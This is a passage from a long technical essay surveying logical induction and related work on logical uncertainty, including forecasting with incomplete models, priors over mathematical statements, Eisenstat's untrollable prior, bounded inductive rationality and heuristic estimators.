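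Conditioning is faster because it changes every price at once, but it depends on prices set before anyone knew ψ would matter. This is a serious weakness with long streams of data. After a thousand bits that look like coin tosses, the price of the whole observed string should be around 2^(-1000). The forecast for the next bit is a ratio of two such prices, so even a tiny error in either can make the forecast badly wrong.

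Releasing the facts avoids this problem, but the market may respond slowly. Neither method is guaranteed to work on an endless camera feed, because the theorems behind both assume that a program can list the facts.

### Changing beliefs without conditioning

A Bayesian would object to releasing ψ in this example, because Bayesians learn a fact by conditioning on it, which would have given 0.60, and the market ended up at 0.50. Abram Demski's essay *Radical Probabilism* offers a reply based on the work of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who argued that conditioning is only one reasonable way to change one's mind.

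Conditioning assumes that the reasoner becomes certain of what it observed, that its probabilities conditional on that observation stay the same, and that its beliefs change only when it observes something. In Jeffrey's best-known example, someone glances at a piece of cloth by candlelight. Suppose they thought the cloth equally likely to be green or blue, and after the glance are 70 per cent sure that it is green. They have not become certain of any sentence, so they have nothing to condition on. Jeffrey's rule is to average the conditional probabilities, weighted by the new probabilities of green and blue. If the cloth came from a shop where 80 per cent of the green cloth and 30 per cent of the blue cloth is wool, the probability that it is wool rises from 0.55 to 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65.

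This rule drops only the first assumption, while radical probabilism drops all three. Demski shows that one can still describe the resulting changes in belief as updates on "virtual evidence". For instance, the glance had the same effect as evidence that is 7/3 times as likely if the cloth is green as if it is blue.

A logical inductor breaks all three assumptions. Its prices and conditional prices can change because a new trader has joined, even without a new observation. These changes are still constrained, because prices converge and today's price comes to match what the inductor currently expects its later price to be.

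One reader of the essay objected that its arguments for convergence and calibration depend either on logical induction or on the agent knowing when it fails to converge or is badly calibrated. The reader suggested that in the second case an ordinary Bayesian might do as well. Another reader asked which bookmakers count, since a bookmaker with far more computing power than the reasoner could simulate it and bet on how its beliefs would change. Demski replied that logical induction gives the most general answer, since it counts only traders with less computing power than the reasoner.

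Demski considers radical probabilism easier to explain than logical induction and a good introduction to it. Radical probabilism drops the assumption that an inductor must condition on its observations, but it does not determine how far the price of φ should move when the camera reports ψ.

### Forecasting with incomplete models

*Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) uses a market, as logical induction does, but to predict observations instead of mathematical statements. Before each observation, a forecaster publishes a probability distribution over all the infinite sequences that could follow. Forecasting theory usually makes one of two assumptions. In the "realizable" setting, one of the hypotheses on a known list generates the data. Kosoy considers this often unrealistic, because it requires the world to be simpler than the forecaster. In the "unrealizable" setting, the data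 may be anything, and the forecaster tries to do about as well as the best hypothesis on the list. Guarantees in this setting usually cover only short-term forecasts.

Kosoy's approach lies in between. The world may be very complicated but still have some simple features, and the forecaster should learn those. For example, if bits arrive in pairs and the second always copies the first, the forecaster should learn to expect the copying even if the first bit of each pair follows no pattern.

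Bayesian mixing does not guarantee that a forecaster will learn a pattern that covers only part of the data. Suppose every even-numbered bit is 1 and the odd-numbered bits are coin tosses. Hypothesis A describes this correctly. Hypothesis B predicts every odd bit correctly with certainty and most even bits too, but it gives about every fourth even bit a 90 per cent chance of being 0. Each odd bit doubles B's weight relative to A, because A gave it a probability of only one half. Each false prediction divides B's relative weight by ten. Four odd bits multiply it by 16, which more than makes up for one false prediction, so B can keep nearly all the weight and mislead the forecaster about every fourth even bit forever. Solomonoff's own mixture doesn't contain B, because no program could predict all the tosses, but other Bayesian mixtures could fail in this way.

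In a market, B would profit from the odd bits only until their prices were right. It would keep losing money on its false predictions to a trader that bets only on even bits, and would eventually run out.

An incomplete model is a set of probability distributions over infinite sequences. The set must be convex, meaning that any weighted average of two members is also a member. For example, all the distributions under which every pair matches form an incomplete model. Using the model means assuming that one of its members is right, without assigning a probability to each.

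Kosoy calls the traders gamblers. A gambler sees all past observations and forecasts, then chooses a bet. The bet's payoff must depend continuously on the whole infinite sequence of observations and on today's forecast. The price of a bet is its average payoff according to the forecast. If the forecast gives the next bit a 40 per cent chance of being 1, a bet that pays 1 dollar if that bit is 1 costs 40 cents. A forecaster "dominates" a gambler if the gambler cannot have unlimited possible gains while its possible losses stay bounded.

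A fixed-point theorem guarantees that for every bet there is a forecast at which the bet cannot win. At this forecast, only the sequences on which the bet pays the most have positive probability, so its price equals its highest payoff. If a gambler bets 0.7 − p dollars on a 1 when the forecast probability is p, this forecast is 0.7, and the gambler bets nothing there.

As LIA does with its traders, Kosoy then gives each gambler a range of budgets and combines all the copies into one gambler. In one version of the proof, the kth gambler has weight 1/k², and its copy with budget b has weight 1/b³. The combined gambler can then lose at most π⁴/36 dollars, or about $2.71. Since the combined gambler never makes a profit, the tenth gambler's copy with a budget of $1 can win at most about $271, compared with $6,144 for the tenth trader in LIA. For the millionth gambler, the limit is about $2.7 trillion,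 also far below LIA's. The difference comes from the weights, not from observation, so a version of LIA could presumably use similar weights.

### The convergence theorem

Kosoy's main theorem shows that for any countable list of incomplete models (one that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on), there is a single forecaster that converges with probability 1 to any model on the list that contains the true source of the data. This means that the distance between the forecast and the model, given the observations so far, tends to 0. The theorem holds even if an adversary chooses the data in response to the forecasts, as long as the data still satisfy the model. In the example of the pairs, the adversary could choose every first bit to make the forecaster's prediction of it inaccurate, and the forecaster would still learn that the second bit copies the first.

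The distance is the Kantorovich–Rubinstein metric, which compares the average values that two distributions give to functions that do not change too sharply between similar sequences. It needs rescaling as the data accumulate. If two sequences that first differ at bit m are 2^(-m) apart, then after twenty observations all the sequences still possible are within a millionth of each other, so any two forecasts count as nearly identical even if they disagree completely about tomorrow. Kosoy therefore allows a different metric for each day. The choice roughly determines how far into the future the forecasts must be reliable.

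The proof assigns a gambler to each model and each level of tolerance. In a simplified version for the pairs, with a tolerance of 0.1, the gambler does nothing if the forecast gives copying a probability of 0.9 or more. If the forecast gives it 0.8, the shortfall is 0.2, which exceeds the tolerance by 0.1, so the gambler buys 0.1 of a share in copying. This costs 8 cents and pays 10, a gain of 2 cents. To limit its risk, the gambler places a new bet only when the best and worst results of its existing bets are at most 1 dollar apart.

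For models that involve chance, the gambler can lose a particular bet, but each bet has an expected gain of at least some fixed fraction of the amount at risk. Kosoy proves that if the forecaster dominates this gambler, then with probability 1 the expected gains available to the gambler's strategy have a finite sum over all days. These gains therefore tend to 0, so the forecast's distance from the model eventually stays below any number greater than 0.1. Repeating the argument for gamblers with tolerances of 1/20, 1/30 and so on shows that the distance tends to 0.

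This setting removes most of the obstacles that a webcam poses for a logical inductor. The gamblers see the data directly, every forecast agrees with the past observations, and the guarantee allows for chance. Unanswerable questions are not an obstacle either, since every bit is eventually observed. A question such as "will there be infinitely many 1s?" never gets a final answer, but gamblers cannot bet on it because a payoff that depends on it isn't continuous.

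The drawback is that the forecaster no longer has to learn any mathematics. From the first day, each forecast is a complete probability distribution that obeys all the laws of probability. The framework contains no sentences of arithmetic and no proofs that are found only later. Kosoy explicitly leaves computing time out of the analysis, and the theorem does not require the forecaster to be computable. MIRI accordingly presented the paper as evidence that the methods of logical induction are useful in sequence prediction "unrelated to logic".

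The theorem also gives no rate of convergence. In the forum debate about Rob's essay, Kosoy guessed that there should be a bound on the total distance by which the forecasts fall outside the range of probabilities that a correct but incomplete model allows for the next observation, though no one in the debate proved it.

### Computing the forecasts

*Learning incomplete models using dominant markets*, a forum post, presents the same convergence result in terms of traders and markets. A follow-up post, *On the computational feasibility of forecasting using gamblers*, considers how hard the forecasts are to compute. A Bayesian with a modest number of hypotheses can forecast efficiently if each hypothesis's probability for the next observation is quick to compute. But a forecaster facing a modest number of gamblers whose bets are equally quick to compute has to find a fixed point, which appears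 to be intractable in general. The post identifies a fairly large class of gamblers for which the problem is tractable, and suggests that this class probably includes the gamblers for incomplete models.

If that is right, learning partial patterns from data may not require the brute-force search that makes LIA impractical. But this work does not return mathematical sentences to the market. Ten years after the 2016 paper, the inductor that uses webcam data and reasons about arithmetic still seems to be only a suggestion.

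## What a good prior over mathematical statements would be

A reasoner needs some opinions before it sees any theorem or observation. Bayesians express these as a probability distribution called a prior. LIA has no such distribution, and its starting opinions are implicit in its numbered list of traders and their weights, which halve with each place on the list.

Reordering the list of traders changes the prices. In the earlier example, a trader who buys a sentence below 0.9 has twice the weight of one who buys it below 0.3, and the price settles at 0.7. If the two swap places, it settles at 0.5. When the deductive process later proves or refutes the sentence, the trader who was wrong loses money and the starting order matters less. An independent sentence is never proved or refuted, so the order could affect its price forever.

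### How weak the Occam bound is

Garrabrant and colleagues prove only one result that favours simplicity, which they call an Occam bound. If the base theory doesn't refute a sentence, the sentence's limit price is at least C × 2^(-κ), where κ is the length of the shortest program that outputs the sentence. The theorem doesn't specify the constant C, which can differ between inductors.

If the shortest program that prints "Peano arithmetic is consistent" is 1,000 bits long and C is, very generously, 1, the bound keeps the limit price above 2^(-1000), or about 10^(-301). The shortest program for the negation is only slightly longer, so a similar bound keeps the price below 1 by a similarly tiny amount, and almost every number between 0 and 1 is allowed.

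The bound also sets only a minimum probability for each sentence, so an inductor can assign a probability of one in a million to a simple independent sentence and 0.9 to a complicated one. The bound can't favour one side of an open question, because a sentence and its negation are nearly equally simple.

### Almost any opinions about finitely many sentences

*Logical Inductor Limits Are Dense Under Pointwise Convergence*, which MIRI (2016) announced in a newsletter, shows that logical inductors have this freedom in their limit prices. For any probability distribution over the complete worlds that the base theory allows, any finite list of sentences, and any positive margin of error, some logical inductor has limit prices within that margin of the distribution's probabilities for every sentence on the list.

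The proof adds an extra trader to LIA and gives it far more money than the others. Let φ be "Peano arithmetic is consistent", with Peano arithmetic as the base theory, and suppose we want the limit price to be 0.9. Each day the extra trader orders 0.9 − p shares of φ at price p, so it buys when p is below 0.9 and sells when p is above it.

To see that this works, suppose we give a weight of 0.9 to the worlds where φ is true and 0.1 to those where it is false. Averaged with these weights, a share is worth 0.90 dollars, so the day's order gains (0.9 − p)², which is never negative. But LIA's combined trader can never be worth more than 1 dollar, and the ordinary traders can lose at most 2 dollars together, so the extra trader can never be worth more than 3 dollars in any plausible world. Its average gains over all days therefore add up to at most 3 dollars. Each day the price is 0.1 or more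 away from the target adds at least 0.01 dollars, so there can be at most 300 such days, and the price must converge to 0.9.

The new market is still a logical inductor. The extra trader's average worth never falls below zero and its worth never exceeds 3 dollars, so it can't lose more than 27 dollars in any plausible world. The ordinary traders can win at most those 27 dollars on top of what they could win before, so their winnings are still bounded.

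The same argument works with any fraction strictly between 0 and 1 in place of 0.9, including 10^(-400). An inductor with that limit price would have a C of at most about 10^(-99) if the sentence's shortest program is 1,000 bits long, so no single C works for all inductors.

With several independent sentences, the extra trader can fix the probability of every combination that the base theory allows. Peano arithmetic proves that if ZFC is consistent, then so is Peano arithmetic, which leaves three combinations: both are consistent, only Peano arithmetic is, or neither is. If we set these at 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98, the resulting inductor assigns probability 0.98 to Peano arithmetic being inconsistent. For any computable f, the probability it assigns on day n to Peano arithmetic having no proof of a contradiction in f(n) or fewer symbols also approaches 1 as n grows. This inductor satisfies the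 logical induction criterion, so every theorem that follows from the criterion holds for it, just as for an inductor that matches most mathematicians' opinions.

The freedom covers only finitely many sentences at a time. Let W be a complete list of truth values that no program can work out, even if it can revise its guess about each sentence finitely many times. One distribution gives W a probability of 1, but every logical inductor's limit prices give it 0. If they gave it more, W would have a probability over one half conditional on some finite part of W. A program could then work out W by tracking which truth value the inductor's prices, conditional on that part, eventually favour for each sentence. But mathematicians will only ever name finitely many sentences, so this restriction does not constrain the opinions that anyone would want to check.

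### Whether a simplicity ordering would help

Kosoy proposes weighting traders by program length. If the results did not depend much on the programming language, this would justify the weights, which otherwise come from an arbitrary list of traders.

Solomonoff's predictor depends only weakly on the choice of programming language, because the length of a program that translates one language into the other limits the effect of switching. Predictions based on different languages also converge with more data. But the predictions of its computable approximations don't always converge in this way, and a logical inductor has to be computable.

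Kosoy left open whether anything similar holds for length-weighted inductors, and Garrabrant raised a closely related question in *Universal Inductors*. A universal inductor is a logical inductor over no axioms. Each day, its prices form a full probability distribution over infinite bit strings, in which each bit can stand for a sentence. *What Are Universal Inductors, Again?* explains that conditioning on the bits for proven theorems turns a universal inductor into a logical inductor for Peano arithmetic, ZFC or another theory.

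Garrabrant asked whether the limits of any two universal inductors dominate each other, meaning that for some ε above 0, each limit gives every string at least ε times the probability the other gives it. If ε were 1/1,000, one limit's total error on any stream of bits, measured by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, could exceed the other's by at most ln 1,000, or about 6.9. No answer appears to have been published as of October 2026.

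A positive answer would be reassuring about long streams of data, but it wouldn't help much with single sentences, because limit prices of 0.9 and 0.01 for the same sentence are compatible with an ε of 0.01. To help there, length weighting would have to give something stronger, such as an ε that could be calculated from the length of a translator.

*The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* shows that averaging two logical inductors, as a Bayesian might average two priors, need not produce a logical inductor, even when both use the same deductive process. Suppose a series of claims takes exponential time to check and looks like coin tosses to any fast program. An inductor built to resist exponential-time traders eventually prices each claim near 1 if it is true and near 0 if it is false, while an ordinary inductor prices them all near 0.5. The average is about 0.75 for true claims and 0.25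 for false ones, so a fast trader can tell them apart by price. If it buys p − 0.5 shares at price p, selling when that number is negative, it earns about 6 cents per claim, and it can do this forever as the claims are settled.

Solomonoff's predictor can't serve as the prior either, because it assigns probability zero to the axioms of Peano arithmetic all being true. If that probability were positive, some program that tosses coins would have a positive chance of printing a completion, which assigns a truth value to every sentence consistently with the axioms. After some finite sequence of tosses, the program's chance of success would then exceed two thirds.

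We could fix those tosses and, for any sentence, simulate the possible continuations until two thirds of them, by probability, had printed a truth value. Fewer than a third can be wrong about a theorem or a refuted sentence, so the majority would be right. This would separate the theorems from the refuted sentences, which no program can do.

### One distribution, updated by proofs

A rival approach starts from a single computable probability distribution over sentences and conditions on each theorem as it is proved. This is attractive because, in the coin-toss problem, updateless decision theory needed a fixed prior to return to and a logical inductor had none. Abram Demski wanted the reasoner to respond to each new proof in a way its earlier self would have endorsed.

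A computable prior can't obey all the laws of probability relative to Peano arithmetic, so the reasoner starts with one that obeys them only relative to a weaker logic, and learns the rest from proofs. In *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, Demski shows that someone who chooses which theorems to reveal, and in what order, can therefore push the reasoner's probability for a sentence up and down at will without telling it anything false.

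The simplest version of the argument, which Demski credits mainly to Garrabrant, applies to any computable distribution that obeys propositional logic and gives no theorem a probability of zero. Let x be a sentence with a probability between 0 and 1. Some theorem t must have a probability of at most one half given x. Otherwise, every theorem would have a probability above one half given x and every disprovable sentence would have one below it, so a program could separate the two by computing these probabilities, which is impossible.

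Because t is a theorem, "x implies t" is also a theorem for any statement x. Suppose x has probability 0.5 and t has probability 0.5 given x. Then "x and t" has probability 0.25, "x and not t" has 0.25, and "not x" has 0.5. Learning "x implies t" rules out "x and not t". This leaves 0.25 for "x and t" and 0.5 for "not x", so the probability of x falls to 1/3.

Each theorem of this kind at least halves the odds on x, so ten of them lower even odds to below 1 in 1,000. The reverse trick uses theorems of the form "not x implies t", each of which at least doubles the odds.

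The same effect occurs in real mathematics. The axiom of choice implies the Banach–Tarski paradox, which says that a solid ball can be cut into finitely many pieces that form two balls of the original size. Someone who learns this may reasonably come to doubt the axiom. In the general case, however, the consequence t is true, and the reasoner just hasn't recognised it yet.

Demski originally proposed conditioning on the statement that a theorem is provable, instead of on the theorem itself, but that version has the same weakness. An adversary can insert extra theorems to make the probabilities of some sentences come arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1 infinitely often. This also works on sentences that will later be proved, so the reasoner could be almost certain of the wrong answer right up to the proof.

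In *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It*, Demski sketches an argument that manipulation is fairly easy for the adversary, who does not need theorems strong enough to halve the odds. If each theorem cuts the odds by only 10%, 66 of them take the odds from 1:1 to below 1:1,000.

This can happen without an adversary. Demski mainly worried that a mathematician might do it to himself by working through proofs in an unfortunate order. A logical inductor doesn't have this particular problem, because its prices converge whatever order the deductive process uses.

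### Eisenstat's prior

One diagnosis is that the reasoner ignores where its information comes from. A person who sees fifty red balls drawn from a pit should conclude that most of the balls are probably red if someone draws them at random, but not if someone is picking out the red ones. Demski's *An Untrollable Mathematician* describes a prior, found by Sam Eisenstat, that treats the order of proofs as information too.

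Eisenstat's prior uses a rule μ for drawing single sentences at random, under which every sentence has some chance of being drawn. The process draws sentences one after another forever, discarding any that contradict the earlier ones by propositional logic. The prior probability of x is the chance that x appears somewhere in the sequence. Demski had used a similar construction before, and Eisenstat added the idea of reading the sequence as the order in which theorems arrive. If the fifth theorem to arrive is t, the reasoner conditions on "the fifth sentence drawn is t", which is more specific than "t is true".

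From then on, sentences under the prior are fresh draws from μ. As long as x is open, it could be the next sentence, so its probability is at least μ(x). Its negation could also be next, so the probability of x is at most 1 − μ(¬x). These limits hold for any choice of theorems.

A small example shows how much an adversary can still do. Suppose only four sentences matter, and that μ gives 0.1 each to x and its negation, and 0.4 each to t and its negation. At the start, x has a probability of 0.5. Once "x implies t" arrives, there are four possibilities for the next draw:

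| Next sentence drawn | Chance | Chance that x is then true |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.1 | 1 |
| not x | 0.1 | 0 |
| t | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| not t | 0.4 | 0 |

The probability of x is now 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.3. If a great many such theorems shared t's weight and the adversary revealed "x implies t" for every one, the probability of x would fall to about one sixth. The adversary can't push it below 0.1.

The probability of x also converges, even if x is independent. Suppose μ(x) is 0.001. We can collect finitely many sentences that together have all but 0.000005 of μ's weight. The chance of drawing a sentence outside the collection before drawing x is then at most half a per cent. Only finitely many logical relations hold among the sentences in the collection, so the deductive process eventually stops revealing new ones. After that, new theorems can barely change the probability of x.

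The limit depends on which theorems eventually arrive but not on their order. The logical induction criterion doesn't guarantee that order is irrelevant for independent sentences. If every theorem of Peano arithmetic arrives, the limit is a probability distribution over completions of Peano arithmetic. A program can calculate the prior to any accuracy, though not necessarily quickly.

But the protection is weak for most sentences. A reader of *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, Demski's hand-drawn explanation of the result, pointed out that the weights in μ add up to 1, so only finitely many sentences can have a weight above any given ε. For example, at most 99 sentences can have a weight above 0.01, and an adversary may be able to swing the probability of nearly every other sentence from about 0.01 to 0.99. The reader found this especially unsatisfying for infinite families of similar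 sentences, such as the instances of one general claim, because it seems unnatural to protect only a few members.

Eisenstat's prior also fails to learn from examples. Let φ_n be the nth sentence in some series of theorems, and suppose the first thousand have been proved. If μ is symmetric between φ_1001 and its negation, including where they occur inside longer sentences, then the probability of φ_1001 is still exactly one half. This is because the prior draws later sentences from the same distribution regardless of what has been proved, except that it excludes contradictions. By provability induction, a logical inductor would eventually assign such sentences probabilities near 1 before their proofs arrived, if a fast program could list them. So resistance to selected proofs means losing the property that makes logical induction most attractive. Demski still called logical induction the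 gold standard for logical uncertainty.

Choosing μ raises the original question again, although the choice is now explicit. Suppose μ weights each sentence by 2^(-L), where L is its length in bits, and a negation sign takes three bits. Then "not x" has an eighth of the weight of x. If no other sentence affects the result, x has probability 8/9. The rule therefore assigns 8/9 to a theory's consistency if "consistent" is the basic word, but 1/9 if "inconsistent" is the basic word and "consistent" is written "not inconsistent".

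### Principles from pure inductive logic

Pure inductive logic, a branch of mathematical logic that developed from Rudolf Carnap's work, studies how to choose a prior. It starts with a reasoner who knows only that the world contains individuals a_1, a_2, a_3 and so on, which may or may not have certain properties. Researchers look for rational principles that the reasoner's starting probabilities should obey.

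Some principles require symmetry. Exchangeability requires that swapping the names of individuals leave every probability unchanged, and strong negation requires the same for swapping a property with its opposite. Other principles forbid dogmatism. Super regularity, for example, gives a positive probability to every sentence that could be true. Still others concern irrelevance, and one of these makes any two sentences independent if they mention no individual in common.

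These conditions can't all hold, though each sounds reasonable. Suppose the individuals are infinitely many ravens. By exchangeability, each raven has the same probability of being black, and by the irrelevance principle, the ravens are independent of one another. If that probability is 0.9, the probability that the first hundred are all black is about 0.00003, and the probability that all of them are black is zero. Yet they could all be black, so super regularity fails. Setting each raven's probability to exactly 1 would give "all ravens are black" a positive probability but would rule out even one white raven. The irrelevance principle also prevents the reasoner from learning, since seeing a million black ravens wouldn't change its probability that the next one is black.

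Carnap's own family of priors drops this kind of independence and does learn. With one property and a standard setting, if m of the first n ravens were black, the probability that the next one is black is (m + 1)/(n + 2). After a thousand ravens, all black, that is 1,001/1,002. But the prior probability that the first n ravens are all black is 1/(n + 1), which shrinks to zero as n grows, so this prior still assigns probability zero to the claim that all ravens are black.

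A logical inductor never rules out a general claim that the base theory leaves open. But it fails Gaifman's requirement that the probability of a general claim approach 1 as confirmed instances accumulate. Pure inductive logic builds this requirement into its definition of probability.

The symmetry principles are also hard to carry over to arithmetic. Two unknown ravens are interchangeable, but 7 and 8 are not, because only 7 is prime. Applying the idea to whole sentences, by treating every independent sentence as equally likely to be true or false, leads to a contradiction. If ZFC is consistent, the sentences "Peano arithmetic is consistent", "ZFC is consistent" and "Peano arithmetic is consistent but ZFC is not" are all independent of Peano arithmetic, so each would get probability 0.5. But Peano arithmetic proves that the first sentence is true exactly when one of the other two is, and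 that those two can't both be true. The probabilities of the last two must therefore add up to that of the first, which is 0.5, but they add up to 1.

### What a satisfying account would have to provide

A good theory of mathematical opinion would give reasons for assigning particular probabilities. Most mathematicians are nearly certain that Peano arithmetic is consistent, because its axioms seem plainly true of the whole numbers and a century of heavy use has turned up no contradiction. The theory should explain why 0.99 is a better probability for this statement than 0.02, even though Peano arithmetic will never settle it if it is true. The logical induction criterion can't provide that explanation, because the density result shows that it permits both values.

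The probabilities a good prior assigns shouldn't depend much on notation. If they change when someone adopts a different programming language or basic vocabulary, we should be able to calculate by how much, as we can for Solomonoff's predictor.

A good prior would also need to learn from patterns, as logical inductors do, and stay stable when proofs are reordered, as Eisenstat's prior does. It is not known whether one computable method can do both in full. Demski hoped that further work on simple random-drawing constructions like Eisenstat's would yield more of the desirable properties. A more general μ, whose weights changed according to which kinds of sentence get proved, might learn some patterns. But the lower bound on each probability exists because the weights stay fixed, so any changes to them would have to be limited.

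## The view that a different framework is needed

Some researchers keep the aim of logical induction but doubt that prices for sentences are the right object to study. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, by Demski, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, presents a theory of choice in which an agent makes decisions and observes rewards without assigning probabilities to sentences. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) proposes a program that takes a quantity and a list of arguments about it and returns a best guess of the quantity's value.

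### Hypotheses that promise rewards

In the theory of choice, an agent faces an endless series of decision problems, each a finite list of options. The agent picks an option, states an estimate of the reward it will get, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory deliberately does not define the rewards the other options would have given, because expectations about actions not taken caused the trouble in the 5-and-10 problem.

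Most theories of repeated choice measure regret, the gap between what the agent earned and what the best alternative would have earned. Oesterheld and colleagues don't use this measure, and they give a version of Newcomb's problem to show why. If p is the probability that the agent picks option 1, then option 1 pays 1/4 + p/2 and option 2 pays p/4 more than that. An agent that always picks option 1 earns 0.75 but has a regret of 0.25, because option 2 would have paid 1. An agent that always picks option 2 has no regret but earns only 0.25.

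Their own test uses hypotheses. A hypothesis is a program that, in each round, recommends an option and promises a reward for taking it. The agent rejects a hypothesis in any round where the promise is higher than the agent's own estimate. It tests a hypothesis by taking the recommended option. The hypothesis's record is the sum, over its tests, of the reward received minus the reward promised. A boundedly rational inductive agent (BRIA) must meet two conditions:

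- It does not overestimate. The average of its estimates minus its rewards, over the first T rounds, tends to zero or less as T grows.
- It covers every hypothesis in some chosen class. For each one, either the agent rejects it only finitely often, or its record falls without limit as the rejections continue.

So the agent may go on rejecting a tempting hypothesis forever only if it also goes on testing it and the promises keep failing.

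In a slightly simplified version of one of the paper's examples, the agent chooses in each round t between a sure payment and a reward equal to the 2^t-th binary digit of π. The payment is 0.3 in odd rounds and 0.8 in even rounds. If the digits look like coin tosses to the agent, it should take the digit in odd rounds and the payment in even rounds, for an average reward of 0.65.

One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises exactly that amount. Its record stays at 0 however often the agent tests it, so the agent can reject it only finitely often. The agent's estimates must therefore eventually be at least 0.3 when the sure payment is 0.3 and at least 0.8 when it is 0.8. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the timing of the tests is unrelated to the digits, its record rises by 0.01 per test on average, so the agent must eventually estimate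 at least 0.49 in every round. The same holds for promises of 0.499, 0.4999 and so on, so in the long run the estimates average at least 0.65. Since the agent does not overestimate, its rewards must average at least 0.65 too. If it cannot predict the digits, it can earn that much only by choosing the option with the higher expected reward in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

Neither condition is enough alone. Without the second, an agent could take the digit every time and alternate between estimates of 0 and 1, which are right on average.

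The promises matter because the simpler rule of following whatever has earned the most on average so far fails when the tests are unrepresentative. Suppose the options are numbers and the agent earns the number it picks. If it tests the policy "pick the largest" mainly in rounds where every number is below 0.5, and a worse policy mainly in rounds with larger numbers, the worse policy can have the higher average. A hypothesis that promises the largest number on offer keeps its promise in whichever rounds the agent tests it.

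### An auction for control

The existence proof is much simpler than the one for LIA. Each hypothesis starts with no money and receives a small allowance every round, for example 1/(t × i²) for the ith hypothesis in round t. It bids the reward it promises or all its money, whichever is less. The highest bidder chooses the option, pays its bid and collects the reward, and the agent uses the bid as its estimate of the reward. Hypotheses that overpromise run out of money, but their allowances continue, so they can always bid again later.

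The auction also keeps the agent's total overestimation from exceeding the total of the allowances. The BRIA criterion doesn't require this bound, which is similar to LIA's ceiling on winnings. With the allowances above, the bound is about 24 over the first million rounds, or an average of 0.000024 a round.

A BRIA can't keep taking the 5 forever in the 5-and-10 problem. The hypothesis "take the 10 and get 1" is correct in every test, so the agent can reject it only finitely often, but that can still be a very large number of rounds. Suppose the main rival recommends the 5 and bids 0.5. The better hypothesis first wins the auction when its allowances add up to more than 0.5, which takes about 150,000 rounds if it is fifth on the list and about 3 × 10^21 if it is tenth.

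The agent must also act on a hypothesis to test it. If the first hypothesis on the list always recommends a disastrous option and promises a reward of 1, it will win roughly 25 of the first million rounds when the other hypotheses bid 0.5. Exploration therefore remains dangerous, although the agent no longer has to act at random.

BRIAs learn to turn down the small gain in Newcomb's problem when a predictor foresees each choice. But the theory is myopic, since it is only about maximizing reward in the present round. No result in the paper shows that an agent will give up 5 points in one case to earn 100 in another, as Garrabrant's coin-toss problem requires.

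Two BRIAs can also learn to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, where Garrabrant's exploring agents drifted into defection. Suppose mutual cooperation pays each player 0.75, mutual defection pays 0.25, and defecting against a cooperator pays 1. In the construction, each agent estimates its reward at 0.7 and usually cooperates. Occasionally, one agent tests a hypothesis that promises more, and the other defects in exactly those rounds. The hypothesis "defect and get 1" therefore earns only 0.25 when tested, so the agent may reject it. The same theorem also allows two BRIAs that defect in 99 rounds out of 100. The BRIA criterion constrains the outcome of the game almost as little as the logical induction criterion constrains the probability of an independent sentence.

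### What the theory of choice leaves open

Oesterheld and colleagues write that a theory that says at what odds to bet on Goldbach's conjecture, or how best to use ten hours of computing, "cannot exist". They require only that an agent learn in the limit, so it need not treat digits of π as even bets from the start. If later rewards don't depend on the agent's early behaviour, one could replace its first billion choices and estimates with nonsense and it would still be a bounded rational inductive agent (BRIA).

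The class of hypotheses is also a choice. It could contain all programs that run within some time limit, all three-layer neural networks or all 8-megabyte programs. As with traders, a computable agent that covers a time-limited class generally needs more time than the hypotheses in it.

The agent's estimates carry less information than an inductor's prices. An agent that must choose between a bet on φ and a sure payment of 0.95 can take the payment nearly every time, and its estimates then show only that it valued the bet at no more than 0.95. Its estimates for φ, ψ and "φ and ψ" need not be consistent with one another unless bets on them come up and hypotheses exploit the inconsistencies. The paper lists as an open question whether a modified criterion could imply coherence properties like those of logical induction.

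### Twin primes and the presumption of independence

Another complaint about logical induction is that it cannot directly use an argument that falls short of proof. Most number theorists believe there are infinitely many twin primes, pairs such as 11 and 13 that differ by two. They have no proof, but they have an argument, which Christiano and colleagues borrow from the mathematician Terence Tao.

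A number picked at random between 1 and N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. Nobody can calculate exactly how often x and x + 2 are both prime, but without any information about how the two events are related, the natural guess is to multiply their probabilities. That gives an estimate of N/(ln N)² pairs, or about 5,240 for N = 1,000,000.

Further arguments revise the estimate. Small numbers are prime more often than large ones, so adding up 1/(ln x)² over the whole range, instead of using the value at a million throughout, raises the figure to about 6,250. If x is a prime above 3, then x + 2 is odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. But x is not divisible by 3, so x + 2 is divisible by 3 half the time instead of a third, which multiplies the estimate by 3/4. The corresponding factor for 5 is 15/16. The product of these factors over all primes, including the doubling, is about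 1.32, which raises the estimate to 8,250. The actual number of pairs is 8,169.

"Formalizing the Presumption of Independence" is named for the rule behind the first step, which is to treat two things as unrelated until an argument shows a relation. The resulting estimate is uncertain for two reasons. The first is chance. Between 10,000 and 10,100, the corrected estimate is about 1.6 twin prime pairs, but there are four, and chance alone would produce four or more about 7 per cent of the time. The second is that someone may find an argument that overturns the estimate. For example, the same multiplication gives probability 1 that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 1, but one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair.

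Fermat's last theorem is a less obvious case. For fourth powers, a similar calculation gives a 2.8 per cent chance that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has a solution, and checking small cases lowers it. For cubes, the calculation predicts that a solution almost surely exists, with about three expected among numbers up to a million, but there are none. The chance of this happening by luck was about 5 per cent. The real reason is that every large solution for cubes would have to come, by a formula, from a smaller one. So if no small solution exists, no solution exists at all, and the estimated probability falls from 1 to 0.

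### Heuristic estimators

Christiano and colleagues formalise this kind of reasoning by analogy with formal proof. A proof checker is a fast program that takes a statement and a supposed proof, and accepts or rejects the proof. A heuristic estimator is a fast program that takes a quantity X and any number of arguments, and returns a number, its best guess at X based on those arguments. If X is 1 when a sentence is true and 0 when it is false, the guess serves as the sentence's probability.

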